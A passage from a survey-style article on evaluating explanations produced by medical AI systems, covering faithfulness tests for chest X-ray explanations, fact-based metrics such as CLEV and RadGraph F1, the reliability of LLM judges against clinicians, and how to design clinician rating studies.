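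Giving explanations of wrong answers a score of zero assumes that they are always false, an assumption *e-ViL* itself calls simplified. An explanation that accurately described how the classifier made its mistake would also score zero. Some explanations of wrong labels also contain accurate information about the image. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), three radiologists rated the factual correctness of chest X-ray explanations from 1 to 7 whether or not the label was right, and some explanations of wrong labels got high ratings. People can therefore judge these cases without a reference, though this takes more expert time.

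### How WeNLEX tests faithfulness

In March 2026, Rio-Torto and colleagues published a chest X-ray system, WeNLEX, that needs as few as five reference explanations for each diagnosis. During training, it has to make its explanations resemble those references as a group, instead of matching one reference for each X-ray. A second requirement, the reconstruction loss, connects the explanations to the classifier:

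1. The generator produces a vector that represents an explanation.
2. Another network turns the vector into an artificial X-ray.
3. The classifier processes the artificial X-ray.
4. Training reduces the difference between the classifier's internal features for the artificial X-ray and for the real one.

If an explanation leaves out something the classifier responded to, the artificial X-ray should lack it too, and the features should differ. But this check could miss the omission, because the network works from the vector, which could contain details that the finished sentence leaves out.

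The researchers then tested the explanations in three ways that don't require a reference for each X-ray.

CheXagent, a model that processes both chest X-rays and text, finds the regions mentioned in an explanation. The researchers mask those regions and run the classifier again. If the explanation mentions the right lower lobe and the classifier relied on it, the label should change. If the classifier relied on the marker instead, the label should stay the same, which would show that the explanation is false.

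**Simulatability** is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the classifier's output. The observer here is CheXagent, which predicts whether a label is present from the explanation alone, the X-ray alone, or both.

The researchers check the stated evidence by using CheXbert, which labels radiology text, to identify the findings an explanation mentions. They compare these with the findings the classifier predicted, whereas an earlier version of the check used the findings in the reference. If the radiologist saw an opacity but the classifier didn't predict one, a faithful explanation shouldn't mention it. The F1 score is averaged over findings, so a rare finding counts as much as a common one.

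The table shows the results with and without the reconstruction loss, and the results of an earlier system trained to imitate a reference for every X-ray. All figures are out of 100. The similarity score is BERTScore computed with CheXbert.

| | Imitates references | WeNLEX without reconstruction loss | WeNLEX with reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence F1 | 10.4 | 7.6 | 9.3 |
| Labels changed by masking (%) | 97.6 | 92.0 | 92.5 |
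| Observer's accuracy, explanation alone (%) | 90.0 | 86.9 | 77.8 |
| Observer's accuracy, explanation and X-ray (%) | 88.3 | 89.2 | 86.7 |
| Similarity to references | 48.0 | 50.4 | 47.5 |

The reconstruction loss raised the evidence F1 from 7.6 to 9.3 and lowered the similarity to references from 50.4 to 47.5. Rio-Torto and colleagues conclude that the explanations became more faithful but slightly less plausible. If so, a developer who chose between the two versions by similarity alone would have picked the one without the loss, which is less faithful.

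But both changes are small. Across three training runs of WeNLEX from different random starting points, the standard deviation was about 1.2 for the evidence F1 and about 3.4 for the similarity score. Differences of 1.7 and 2.9 between single runs could therefore be due to chance.

The similarity score also covers only 128 of the 1,038 explanations (12%), because the researchers scored only those with the same diagnosis and evidence labels as their references. The other tests have the major advantage of covering all 1,038, including explanations of wrong labels.

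### What the WeNLEX tests can miss

The imitating system did better than both versions of WeNLEX on the masking and evidence tests, although Rio-Torto and colleagues argue that imitation produces unfaithful explanations. The comparison isn't exact, because that system explains a different classifier, one that was trained together with its generator. Still, either imitation was more faithful here than they expected, or the tests don't measure faithfulness very well.

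One reason to doubt the tests is that masking changed more than 90% of the labels for every system, so it hardly distinguished between them. Another is that a covered X-ray looks unlike anything the classifier saw in training, so its label might change wherever the cover is. The paper doesn't report results for a cover of the same size in a random place, which would help to settle this.

The evidence test compares two outputs of the classifier, "consolidation" and "pneumonia", and does not show that one led to the other. The marker could have caused both. The generator also receives all the classifier's predictions as input, so it can match the evidence by repeating them.

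Simulatability has a different problem because many explanations name the label. An observer who reads "The findings are consistent with pneumonia" can give the classifier's answer without learning any reason for it. Measuring how much the explanation adds to the X-ray is more informative. CheXagent was right 82.5% of the time with the X-ray alone, so the explanations added 6.7 percentage points without the reconstruction loss and 4.2 with it. But these gains could also come from explanations that name the label.

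A harder test would ask the observer to predict the classifier's output for new X-rays. Someone who believed the consolidation explanation would wrongly expect the label to stay the same if the marker were missing. Kayser and colleagues consider this test the closest measure of full transparency, but say it has limited use in radiology because the predictions are so nuanced and the explanations so specific to each label.

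CheXagent is also a poor substitute for a doctor. The reconstruction loss lowered its accuracy when given only the text from 86.9% to 77.8%, and Rio-Torto and colleagues suggested that this might be because the new explanations were less like the text CheXagent had learned from. If so, the score partly measures how familiar the wording is to one model.

In their version for patients, GPT-4o had rewritten the references in plain language. CheXagent's accuracy from the text alone fell from 90.5% to 64.4%, while masking changed about 91% of labels for both versions. In one explanation, "atelectasis or scarring" (atelectasis is a partial collapse of the lung) had become "barely visible". A person might not recover the diagnosis from that either, but in other cases a patient might understand the plain version better than the original. Only a test with people could show which cases those are.

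### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Faithfulness is easier to test when the explanation is a set of words highlighted in the input text, because researchers can delete words and see how the classifier's output changes. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, measures faithfulness this way and treats plausibility separately, as agreement with the words that people highlighted.

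*Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 128,649 pathology reports on cancer patients. The classifier had to decide which of 69 parts of the body the cancer had started in. Specialists had highlighted 99,125 passages that justified the correct answer. These passages averaged about 14 words and covered about 4% of the text.

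Let p(all) be the probability that the classifier gives its predicted label when it reads the whole report. Let p(only) be the probability it gives that label when it reads only the highlighted words, and p(without) the probability when it reads everything else. Then:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(all) − p(only))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(all) − p(without))

Sufficiency is high if the highlighted words are enough to produce the prediction. Comprehensiveness is high if the classifier becomes much less certain of the prediction without them. Suppose the classifier gives "breast" a probability of 0.90 from the whole report, 0.70 from the highlighted words alone and 0.85 from the rest of the report. Sufficiency is 1 − (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.80, but comprehensiveness is only 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. The highlighted words support the prediction quite well, yet the classifier is almost as certain without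 them. Researchers consider a set of words faithful only if both scores are high.

Readers have to check which version of the sufficiency formula a paper uses. In the original definition, which Ambsdorf describes, sufficiency is p(all) − p(only), so a low value is good.

The specialists' passages had low comprehensiveness scores, below those published for highlights in non-medical texts. Metzner and colleagues also trained separate classifiers on the whole reports, on the highlighted passages and on the reports without those passages. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on complete reports not used in training.

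| Training text | Simpler classifier | Better classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Whole reports | 88.5% | 90.0% |
| Reports without the highlighted passages | 88.1% | 90.0% |
| Highlighted passages only | 80.1% | 78.0% |

Removing the specialists' reasons made almost no difference. Metzner and colleagues conclude that a classifier may rely less on text a person would find crucial, and may instead use details that seem irrelevant to people or accidental patterns in the data. So even an expert's reason for the correct label, used as the reference for a score, can be a poor guide to what a classifier depends on.

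The experiment shows that a classifier can learn to do without the highlighted words, perhaps because a report often names the affected organ in several ways. It doesn't prove that a different classifier, trained on whole reports, ignores those words. The two scores are also weak evidence because they may depend on the classifier's confidence. Sufficiency tended to be higher, and comprehensiveness lower, for the more common cancers. Metzner and colleagues think this is because the classifier is more confident about those cancers, not because the specialists highlighted better passages for them.

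Free-text explanations add another difficulty because their words aren't part of the input. To delete "right lower lobe consolidation" from an X-ray, one must first decide which pixels the phrase refers to. The masking test in WeNLEX is a form of comprehensiveness that uses CheXagent to choose those pixels.

Ambsdorf avoided having to locate the words by estimating which parts of the input most influenced the explanation, then testing how much the answer depended on those parts. He also directly measured how similar the influences on the answer and on the explanation were. For individual explanations, the correlations between these measures were below 0.2, so an explanation could easily look faithful on one measure and unfaithful on another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls faithfulness an open validation problem because the classifier's decision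 process isn't directly observable and different indirect tests can lead to different conclusions.

### Why plausibility still matters to a doctor

A doctor might not need to know how the classifier works. The doctor has to decide whether the patient has pneumonia, and can use "right lower lobe consolidation" to know where to look. If the consolidation is there, it supports the diagnosis even if the classifier relied on the marker. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) quotes an expert who makes the similar point that a language model can add something correct that played no part in the original classification. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation must be plausible before users can understand it, and that they must understand it before it can be useful.

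This is a good reason to measure plausibility, as long as nobody presents the result as evidence of how the classifier decided. A developer checking whether a classifier will fail at a new hospital needs to know about the marker, which the consolidation sentence omits. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) objects to plausibility as a goal even for ordinary users, since they want to understand a decision, not be persuaded that it is correct.

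The argument also depends on doctors using the explanation to check the label. Kayser and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists. Each participant examined 80 chest X-rays, each with a suggested finding, and 70% of the suggestions were correct. A quarter of the X-rays came with no explanation, and the rest came with a sentence, a saliency map or both. The sentences came from a model trained on MIMIC-NLE.

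Text explanations alone made participants rely too much on the system's suggestions. Adding a saliency map reduced this problem, and the combination was the most useful explanation. An explanation's effect also depended on whether its quality matched the correctness of the label. In one case, the system wrongly suggested atelectasis and gave a poor explanation, which helped participants notice the mistake. In another, it wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and explanations that the radiologists had rated highly misled participants into agreeing.

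## Which other automatic checks catch clinical errors?

In the pneumonia example, BLEU and ROUGE score the two wrong explanations, B and C, higher than the sound paraphrase, A. Medical researchers have tried two other kinds of automatic check. One extracts the clinical facts from the generated text and the reference, then compares them. The other uses an LLM judge to grade the generated text.

### CLEV: comparing the evidence

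Kayser and colleagues expected ordinary scores to do badly on MIMIC-NLE, so they also proposed the clinical evidence score, or CLEV. CheXbert labels the findings that each explanation gives as evidence, and CLEV is the share of generated explanations whose labels exactly match those of their references. If a reference cites a lung opacity and a consolidation as evidence of pneumonia, an explanation that cites only the consolidation counts as wrong.

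| System | Clinician's rating (1–5) | CLEV (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| RATCHET | 2.90 | 74.7 |
| DPT | 2.66 | 74.9 |
| TieNet | 2.60 | 78.0 |

CLEV ranked the three systems in the reverse of the clinician's order. This could be chance, but Kayser and colleagues offer a likely reason. Most of the evidence labels in their dataset are "lung opacity", which doesn't specify the opacity's location, size or appearance. The explanation "There is an opacity that may represent pneumonia" therefore passes whenever the reference cites an opacity anywhere in the lungs. If opacity were the only evidence in 75 of 100 references, a system could get a CLEV of 75 by writing this sentence every time, without using the X-ray.

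CLEV is also wrong for all three candidates in the pneumonia example, assuming CheXbert labels them as a reader would. B and C pass because they cite a consolidation, as the reference does, and A fails because it cites an opacity, which is a different label.

### Side and negation

The table lists the facts that a check would need to sort the candidates correctly.

| | Sign | Side | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
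| Reference | consolidation | right | supported |
| Candidate A | opacity | right | supported |
| Candidate B | consolidation | left | supported |
| Candidate C | consolidation | right | denied |

A check that extracts only the sign wrongly accepts B and C. To reject B, it must also extract the side, and to reject C, it must extract whether the text supports or denies the diagnosis. To accept A, it also needs a medical vocabulary that lists consolidation as a kind of opacity.

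Even then, the result depends on how the check combines the facts. Each candidate differs from the reference in one column, so averaging the columns would give all three a score of 2/3. The check has to fail any candidate with a wrong side or a reversed diagnosis, even if the other columns match.

Some recent metrics use richer labels. *RadSEM* (2026) describes labels that combine a finding with its presence or absence, location, side, severity, size and appearance. *RadRef* (November 2026) needs no reference because it compares a report with a model's estimates from the image. But it doesn't score side, severity or change over time, so it would miss the error in B.

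### RadGraph F1

RadGraph F1 is a well-known score that does use side and negation. Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *RadGraph*, had radiologists mark the facts in 500 chest X-ray reports, then trained a program to do the same. The program marks words for anatomy, such as "lobe", and words for observations, such as "consolidation". Each observation is definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. Three relations connect the marked words:

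- **Located at** connects an observation to a part of the body, such as "consolidation" to "lobe".
- **Modify** connects a word to one that it qualifies, such as "right" to "lobe".
- **Suggestive of** connects a sign to what it implies, such as "consolidation" to "pneumonia".

*Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*, a review, describes RadGraph F1 as the average of two F1 scores, one for the marked words and one for the relations between them. Words match if they have the same wording and type, and relations match if they have the same type and connect the same words.

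Applying these rules by hand gives the following scores for the three candidates. The trained program might mark some words differently.

| | Words matched | F1 for words | Relations matched | F1 for relations | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5 in total | | 4 in total | | |
| A | 2 of 6 | 0.36 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0.18 |
| B | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| C | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 3 of 3 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

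RadGraph F1 scores candidate A far below the others, just as word overlap does. The program extracts "left" in B and marks pneumonia as absent in C, but each error affects only one word and one relation. Candidate A matches almost nothing because "opacity" doesn't match "consolidation" and "base" doesn't match "lobe".

Extraction errors add to the problem. Jain and colleagues' program had an F1 of 0.94 for marked words and 0.82 for relations on reports from the hospital that supplied its training data, but 0.91 and 0.73 on reports from another hospital. "Suggestive of", the relation closest to an explanation, made up less than 5% of the relations in the training reports, so the overall scores are a poor measure of how well the program finds it.

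RadGraph F1 has done better on whole reports. According to Tran and colleagues, it agreed with radiologists' evaluations more closely than any other single score in the studies that compared them. Only RadCliQ, which combines it with BLEU, BERTScore and a CheXbert similarity, agreed more closely. As with the dental reports, this result may not hold for a short explanation, where only one fact may matter.

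### What happens when one fact changes

Li and colleagues also tested how fact-based scores respond to serious errors and harmless changes in radiology reports. The table shows the average scores (0–100) for two kinds of change. CheXbert F1 compares the status of 14 findings, and GREEN uses a language model to find and explain clinical errors.

| | Wrong location | Location reworded | Wrong negation | Negation reworded |
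|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert F1 | 99.9 | 95.4 | 69.2 | 83.8 |
| RadGraph F1 | 90.5 | 61.3 | 89.2 | 39.1 |
| GREEN | 66.6 | 78.2 | 80.6 | 82.5 |

CheXbert F1 hardly changed when the location was wrong, because its labels don't include location, but it did penalise reversed negations more than harmless rewording. RadGraph F1 was much higher for both kinds of serious error than for the harmless changes. One harmless change replaced "left retrocardiac opacity" with "opacity behind the heart on the left side", which means the same thing but doesn't match word for word.

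GREEN was the only one of the three with lower scores for both kinds of serious error, though the difference for negation was tiny. Each figure comes from only ten pairs of texts. The researchers also shortened many of the harmless pairs, which exaggerates the effect of rewording.

One response is to score the side separately. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) computes RadGraph F1 using only "left", "right" and the words connected to them. If that means only directly connected words, candidates A and B both score 0.25, although B has the correct lobe on the wrong side and A has the correct side but a different name for the area. C scores 1 because its error doesn't involve the side.

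*RadMatch* (2026) counts errors instead of averaging over facts. It sorts findings into critical, urgent, notable and routine, and its main score is the number of errors per report in the first three groups. A serious error therefore counts the same in a one-sentence text as in a long report. Counting suits explanations better than averaging does, if the software recognises the error and sorts it correctly.

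All of these checks would still penalise the explanation that cites a new opacity, fever and cough, because the reference gives a different reason.

### Exact and semantic matches in cancer staging

A stricter option is to accept only explanations that match the reference completely. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Automated Pathologic TN Classification Prediction and Rationale Generation*. They trained six language models to read reports on surgically removed lung tumours, assign each tumour a T category (based on its size and extent) and an N category (based on its spread to lymph nodes), and give the reasons.

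They rejected BLEU and ROUGE because a text with the wrong tumour size or stage could still score high. In the staging manual they used, a tumour of more than 5 cm and up to 7 cm is associated with T3, and a larger one with T4. If the reference is "The tumour measures 6.8 cm in greatest dimension", changing 6.8 to 7.8 moves the tumour from T3 to T4, but ROUGE-1 is still 0.875.

Kim and colleagues used two simpler measures instead:

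exact match ratio = outputs identical to the reference ÷ all outputs

semantic match ratio = outputs with the same meaning as the reference ÷ all outputs

The table shows the results for four of the models on 644 reports. The category and the reasons both had to match.

| Model | Exact match | Semantic match |
|---|---|---|
| Orca 2 (13B) | 0.863 | 0.864 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.636 | 0.771 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.262 | 0.377 |
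| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.187 | 0.456 |

The best model scored almost the same on exact and semantic matches because it had learned to reproduce the standard sentences. Llama 3 more often gave the right reasons in other words, so exact matching underrated it. It ranked below Mistral on exact matches but above it on semantic ones.

Exact matching never accepts a wrong number, side or negation, but it is useful only when there is one standard way to write the answer. Candidates A, B and C would all fail. Semantic matching would probably sort them correctly, but it isn't automatic, because two experts decided which outputs had the same meaning. In one difficult case, the reference describes lymph node information as "missing or not submitted", while the model's output was "missing or not insufficient". Taken literally, "not insufficient" means there was enough information, but it was probably an error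 for "insufficient".

### Using a language model to extract the facts

A large language model can do some of this work because it can match facts that are worded differently. In *AgentsEval* (Fu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a model first lists the important clinical points in the reference. It then finds what each text says about each point and gives a score of 1 if the meanings are the same, 0.5 if they are similar and 0 if they differ. The final score is the average, which users can weight towards the most important points.

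The researchers tested this on rewritten versions of 100 chest CT reports. These are the results for the impressions.

| Change | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | AgentsEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong paraphrase, same meaning | 16.9 | 50.0 | 90.7 | 80.1 |
| Slightly different meaning | 77.1 | 79.5 | 95.7 | 47.0 |
| Most statements wrong | 22.8 | 43.8 | 90.0 | 10.7 |

Of these scores, only AgentsEval was highest for the paraphrase. It may be too strict, though, because its average score was only 47 for the "slightly different" group, which includes changes few doctors would consider serious, such as "tiny lesion" to "small lesion".

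The method may not depend on its separate steps. Fu and colleagues also gave a language model a short prompt to rate how similar two reports were in meaning. On two datasets in which physicians had marked the errors, its ratings had Spearman correlations of 0.931 and 0.900 with the error levels, compared with 0.933 and 0.927 for AgentsEval. The size of the model mattered more. AgentsEval couldn't separate wrong reports from paraphrases when it used a model with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but it could with models of 32 billion or more.

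### LLM judges need an expert's reasoning

MedThink-Bench, the set of 500 medical questions with experts' reasoning steps, gives the clearest evidence of what an LLM judge needs. Zhou and colleagues had a judge grade the twelve models' explanations twice, with and without those steps.

| | Experts | Judge with the steps | Judge without the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation with experts | – | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.01 to 0.27 |
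| Lowest average for a model | 0.453 | 0.482 | 0.823 |
| Highest average for a model | 0.759 | 0.769 | 0.907 |

With the steps, the judge agreed with the experts on the best and worst models, and its averages were close to theirs. Without them, it rated everything highly and hardly distinguished good explanations from bad ones. Its correlations were no better than those of BLEU or BERTScore.

The comparison somewhat favours the judge that had the steps, because the experts based their scores on those steps and only this judge could check them. The result shows that a judge can apply an expert's checklist, which is easier than deciding whether unfamiliar reasoning is sound.

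Small judges did badly even with the checklist. Zhou and colleagues gave ten judges the same explanations, all written by one model. Seven of the judges, including GPT-4o-mini, gave average scores between 0.522 and 0.553. The other three, Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, gave higher averages, from 0.704 to 0.891. Rewording the prompt had a much smaller effect than changing the judge, with averages from 0.538 to 0.567 across five versions.

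The MedThink-Bench judge was also slower than the text-comparison scores, taking about 35 times as long, but it took only a twelfth of the time the experts did. This doesn't count the time the experts had spent writing the steps.

*MATRI* (2026), which describes an assistant for maternal health questions, reports a similar result. Its judge agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time until it was given the source passages and told to check claims against them instead of its own knowledge.

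### Judges that approve known failures

In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges would approve explanations that people had already rejected. Two models had reasoned through 40 rare cases, each in five versions with progressively fewer clues. Two physicians and two senior medical interns rated the results from 0 to 1 on seven qualities, such as the precision of the diagnosis and the use of evidence. The researchers collected 142 failures, rated 0.25 or less.

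Four judges received each failure, along with the full case, the rating guide and the correct diagnosis. A score of 0.75 or more counted as approval.

| Judge | Failures approved |
|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (a medical model) | 138 of 138 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 126 of 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 80 of 141 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 of 142 |

In one case, a baby had a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but the model diagnosed one in the first part of the small intestine. The automated judges gave this diagnosis full marks, although they were given the correct answer. Like candidate B, the diagnosis identified the right kind of problem in the wrong place.

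GPT-4o-mini approved 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses but 97.0% of the failures in differential reasoning, the weighing of alternative diagnoses. It had the correct diagnosis to compare with, but no expert's account of the reasoning. This fits the MedThink-Bench result, where the same model gave sensible averages when it had the experts' reasoning steps.

All four judges in this test are small models and old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to current models. The test set also contains only failures, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. HuatuoGPT rated its own explanations 0.882 on average, while other judges gave them 0.786. Ajmal M. and colleagues report this as favouritism, but a judge that approves every failure is lenient towards all models, and that alone could explain the gap.

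### Judges and clinicians in Rwanda

Larger LLM judges have problems too. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) used questions from Rwandan community health workers, answered by five language models and by local clinicians. Six other clinicians, in two groups, rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as logical reasoning and possible harm, and discussed any large disagreements. Five LLM judges then rated the same answers.

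A judge matched the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. The last column shows the factor by which the odds of a higher rating rose when an answer was one standard deviation longer. A value of 1 would mean length had no effect.

| Rater | Criteria matched (of 11) | Usual error | Effect of length on odds |
|---|---|---|---|
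| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | mixed | × 2.57 |
| MedGemma | 3 | mixed | × 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | too harsh | × 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | too lenient | × 3.38 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | mixed | × 1.98 |
| Clinicians | – | – | × 1.20 |

Even where a judge matches clinicians, the match is in average scores, so the judge can still misjudge individual answers. The average kappa was 0.22 between a judge and a clinician, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two judges. Agreement between two judges therefore isn't good evidence that a clinician would agree with them.

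Combining the judges helped only a little. The best weighted average matched the clinicians on five criteria, but the researchers had chosen its weights to fit those same clinicians' ratings. A simple average of all five judges matched the clinicians on one criterion.

No judge found demographic bias (unfair treatment based on, for example, age, sex or ethnicity) in roughly 3,000 answers, although the clinicians found some. Most judges were also too lenient about irrelevant content, but not about missing information. A judge might therefore flag an explanation that leaves out the consolidation but miss an irrelevant sentence about the heart.

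The judges' main advantage was price. The most expensive one cost about $0.12 per answer, compared with $9.17 for a clinician.

Williams and colleagues contrast their results with HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, where GPT-4.1 matched doctors on all 34 criteria. HealthBench uses yes-or-no questions written for each case, such as whether an answer names the right dose, while the Rwandan study used general scales. Specific questions seem easier for judges. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 only had to extract facts, such as which diagnoses a text listed or whether a clinician's argument had changed the final diagnosis. A clinician checked the results and found precision of at least 0.95 and recall of at least 0.96.

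### Validating a judge before use

Good results from an LLM judge in one setting may not carry over to another. *HealMed* (2026) compared an LLM judge's scores with those of medical experts on answers in three languages. The concordance coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical, was 0.77 for Thai, 0.56 for Chinese and 0.11 for Japanese. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, reports that LLM judges of clinical summaries often miss invented facts and in some cases follow experts' ratings less closely than BERTScore does.

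Researchers therefore need to test a judge on the kind of text, language and reference they plan to use. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends comparing the judge with physicians on each criterion separately. An overall figure would have hidden the difference between GPT-4o-mini's 15.5% and 97.0%.

For chest X-ray explanations, the test set should include sound paraphrases as well as near-copies with the wrong side, a reversed negation or a wrong number. Researchers can then measure how many wrong explanations the judge approves and how many sound ones it rejects. Suppose 100 of 1,000 explanations are wrong, and a judge approves half of the wrong ones and 90% of the sound ones. It approves 50 wrong explanations and 810 sound ones, so 5.8% of the approved explanations are wrong, and it rejects 90 sound ones.

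The test set also has to be large enough. If a judge catches all of 20 planted errors, its true miss rate could be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. With 100 errors and no misses, the upper limit falls to about 3%. These figures apply only to the model and prompt tested, so researchers need to repeat the test when either changes.

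## How should automatic scores be combined with clinicians' ratings?

A practical approach is to score every explanation automatically and have clinicians rate a sample. Published studies support several parts of this approach, mostly for longer texts such as discharge notes. Other parts are based on arithmetic or on how the scores work.

### What the raters should see

Raters shouldn't know who or what wrote each text, because they may judge a machine's work more strictly or more leniently. *Impact of a Digital Scribe System on Clinical Documentation Time and Quality* (2024) shows one way to arrange this. Students summarised recorded consultations by hand, with software, or by editing the software's version. The researchers then shuffled the summaries and gave them to other students, who listened to the whole recording before rating them.

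For an X-ray explanation, the equivalent is for clinicians to examine the image before reading the text. Otherwise, candidate B looks sensible even though it puts the pneumonia in the wrong lung.

The shuffled set should also include the reference explanation, because ratings are hard to interpret without a human text for comparison. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024) studied the notes that emergency doctors write when another team takes over a patient. A language model's notes averaged 4.52 out of 5 for correctness, which is high but below the 4.90 for the doctors' own notes. In MIMIC-NLE, the radiologists' own explanations also got low ratings, which made the systems' low ratings look less bad.

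Burn, Zwick and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, left human notes out of their main comparison. Nine physicians rated 150 generated notes, five for each of 30 hospital stays, without knowing which model or prompt had produced each one. In a separate test, four other doctors tried to tell 30 notes by the best model from 30 human ones and were right 51.7% of the time, close to chance. The researchers could therefore have included human notes in the main comparison without the physicians recognizing them.

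Raters also need to know what information they may use, since the radiologists who wrote the references may have known the patient's history. Raters could give two ratings, one from the image alone and one after reading the history. A large difference between the two would identify explanations that depend on facts the system never had.

The sample should also include explanations of wrong labels, which similarity scores usually leave out.

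### Separate questions instead of one grade

Researchers often rate clinical notes with the nine-question Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9). Burn and colleagues used a modified version in which physicians gave each note 1 to 5 points for each of nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness, organisation, usefulness and freedom from invented facts. Each note's total score could range from 9 to 45.

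A total score can hide a dangerous error. A note with invented facts might get 1 for accuracy and 5 for each of the other eight qualities, for a total of 41. A sound but plain note with 4 for every quality would get only 36.

Style also strongly influences the total. A model that the researchers trained on the hospital's own notes got the highest median, 33, compared with 28 for the same model without training or examples. Its lead was largest for structure and tone, although the physicians also found fewer inconsistencies in its notes. BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore also ranked this model first. But a model that has learned the hospital's style will do well on all of these measures, so their agreement is only modest evidence that its notes were medically better.

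For a one-sentence explanation, five separate questions cover most of what a doctor needs to know. The table gives illustrative answers for four explanations of the right-sided pneumonia.

| Question | A: paraphrase | B: wrong side | C: negated | "The findings are consistent with pneumonia" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct:** is every statement true of this patient? | yes | no | no | yes |
| **Supported:** would the stated signs justify the label? | yes | yes | no | no signs stated |
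| **Complete:** does it give the main sign and its location? | yes | no | yes | no |
| **Useful:** does it help a doctor check the label? | yes | no | no | no |
| **Potentially harmful** if a doctor believed it? | no | possibly | yes | unlikely |

B and the stock phrase fail for different reasons, so their developers would have to fix different things. Giving each a single grade of 2 out of 5 would hide this.

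Yeh, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care*, surveyed specialists about which qualities raters should judge. A panel of 58 people from 12 countries and regions reviewed a list for AI advice in intensive care, and 42 of them voted on whether each item was necessary. The researchers calculated:

content validity ratio = (number of "necessary" votes − half the voters) ÷ half the voters

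The ratio is 1 if everyone considers an item necessary and 0 if exactly half do. All 42 voters considered accuracy necessary, but only 28 said the same of "mechanistic understanding", which gives a ratio of (28 − 21) ÷ 21 = 0.33. The researchers required each item to get at least 70% of the votes, so they dropped that item and two others. The final list has 21 items in six groups: integration, mastery, precision, applicability, comprehensiveness and timeliness.

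Several items match the five questions above, including accuracy, correct clinical reasoning, and benefits and harms. Another item, transparency about uncertainty, would be useful to add. Researchers can leave out items that don't fit an explanation of an X-ray label, such as how soon to reassess a patient. The digital scribe study similarly left out two PDQI-9 questions that its raters couldn't answer.

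The vote shows what specialists think raters should look for, but not that two raters would agree or that better ratings lead to better care. Yeh and colleagues say they haven't yet linked the ratings to patients' outcomes. The voters were also mostly from Taiwan (25 of 42).

### How serious is the error?

Errors need to be rated by severity as well as counted, because only some would change a patient's treatment. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, developed a way to rate severity in notes that GPT-4 wrote from consultations. Two clinicians compared each sentence of a note with the transcript and marked any unsupported statement. They also looked for relevant parts of the transcript that the note left out. An error counted as major if leaving it uncorrected could change the diagnosis or treatment, and as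 minor otherwise.

| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statements | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of errors) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (17% of errors) |

Omissions were nine times as common as unsupported statements, but there were only about three times as many major ones.

The researchers then estimated the risk of each kind of major error from its likelihood and its possible consequence. Likelihood ranged from under 1% to over 90% of notes, and consequences ranged from a brief upset for one patient to several deaths. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (2026), physicians in Kenya likewise rated the likelihood and severity of harm separately.

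The same error can be more serious in one explanation than in another. Naming the wrong lung might not change the antibiotics for pneumonia, but it could lead a doctor to put a chest drain into the wrong side of a patient with pneumothorax. Many errors are mild. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) found invented and missing information in summaries of 100 emergency visits, but the average error had a low potential for harm.

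Asgari and colleagues also show why developers need these ratings for new versions, since a change that seems likely to make notes more accurate can add errors. When they extracted a list of facts from each transcript before the model wrote the note, major unsupported statements rose to 25, from 4 with an earlier prompt on the same 25 consultations. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which has its own note-writing product, so independent tests of the framework would be valuable.

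### Training raters and reporting agreement

*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviews 71 studies in which people rated health-related texts written by language models. Most panels had five or fewer members, and raters' subjectivity was one of the main limitations researchers reported. *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that many rating schemes come from projects with only one rater, and that some papers give no figure for agreement.

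Training can catch misunderstandings early. Asgari and colleagues required clinicians to take a short course and pass a questionnaire before taking part. In the Kenyan study, raters discussed unclear ratings before the full evaluation.

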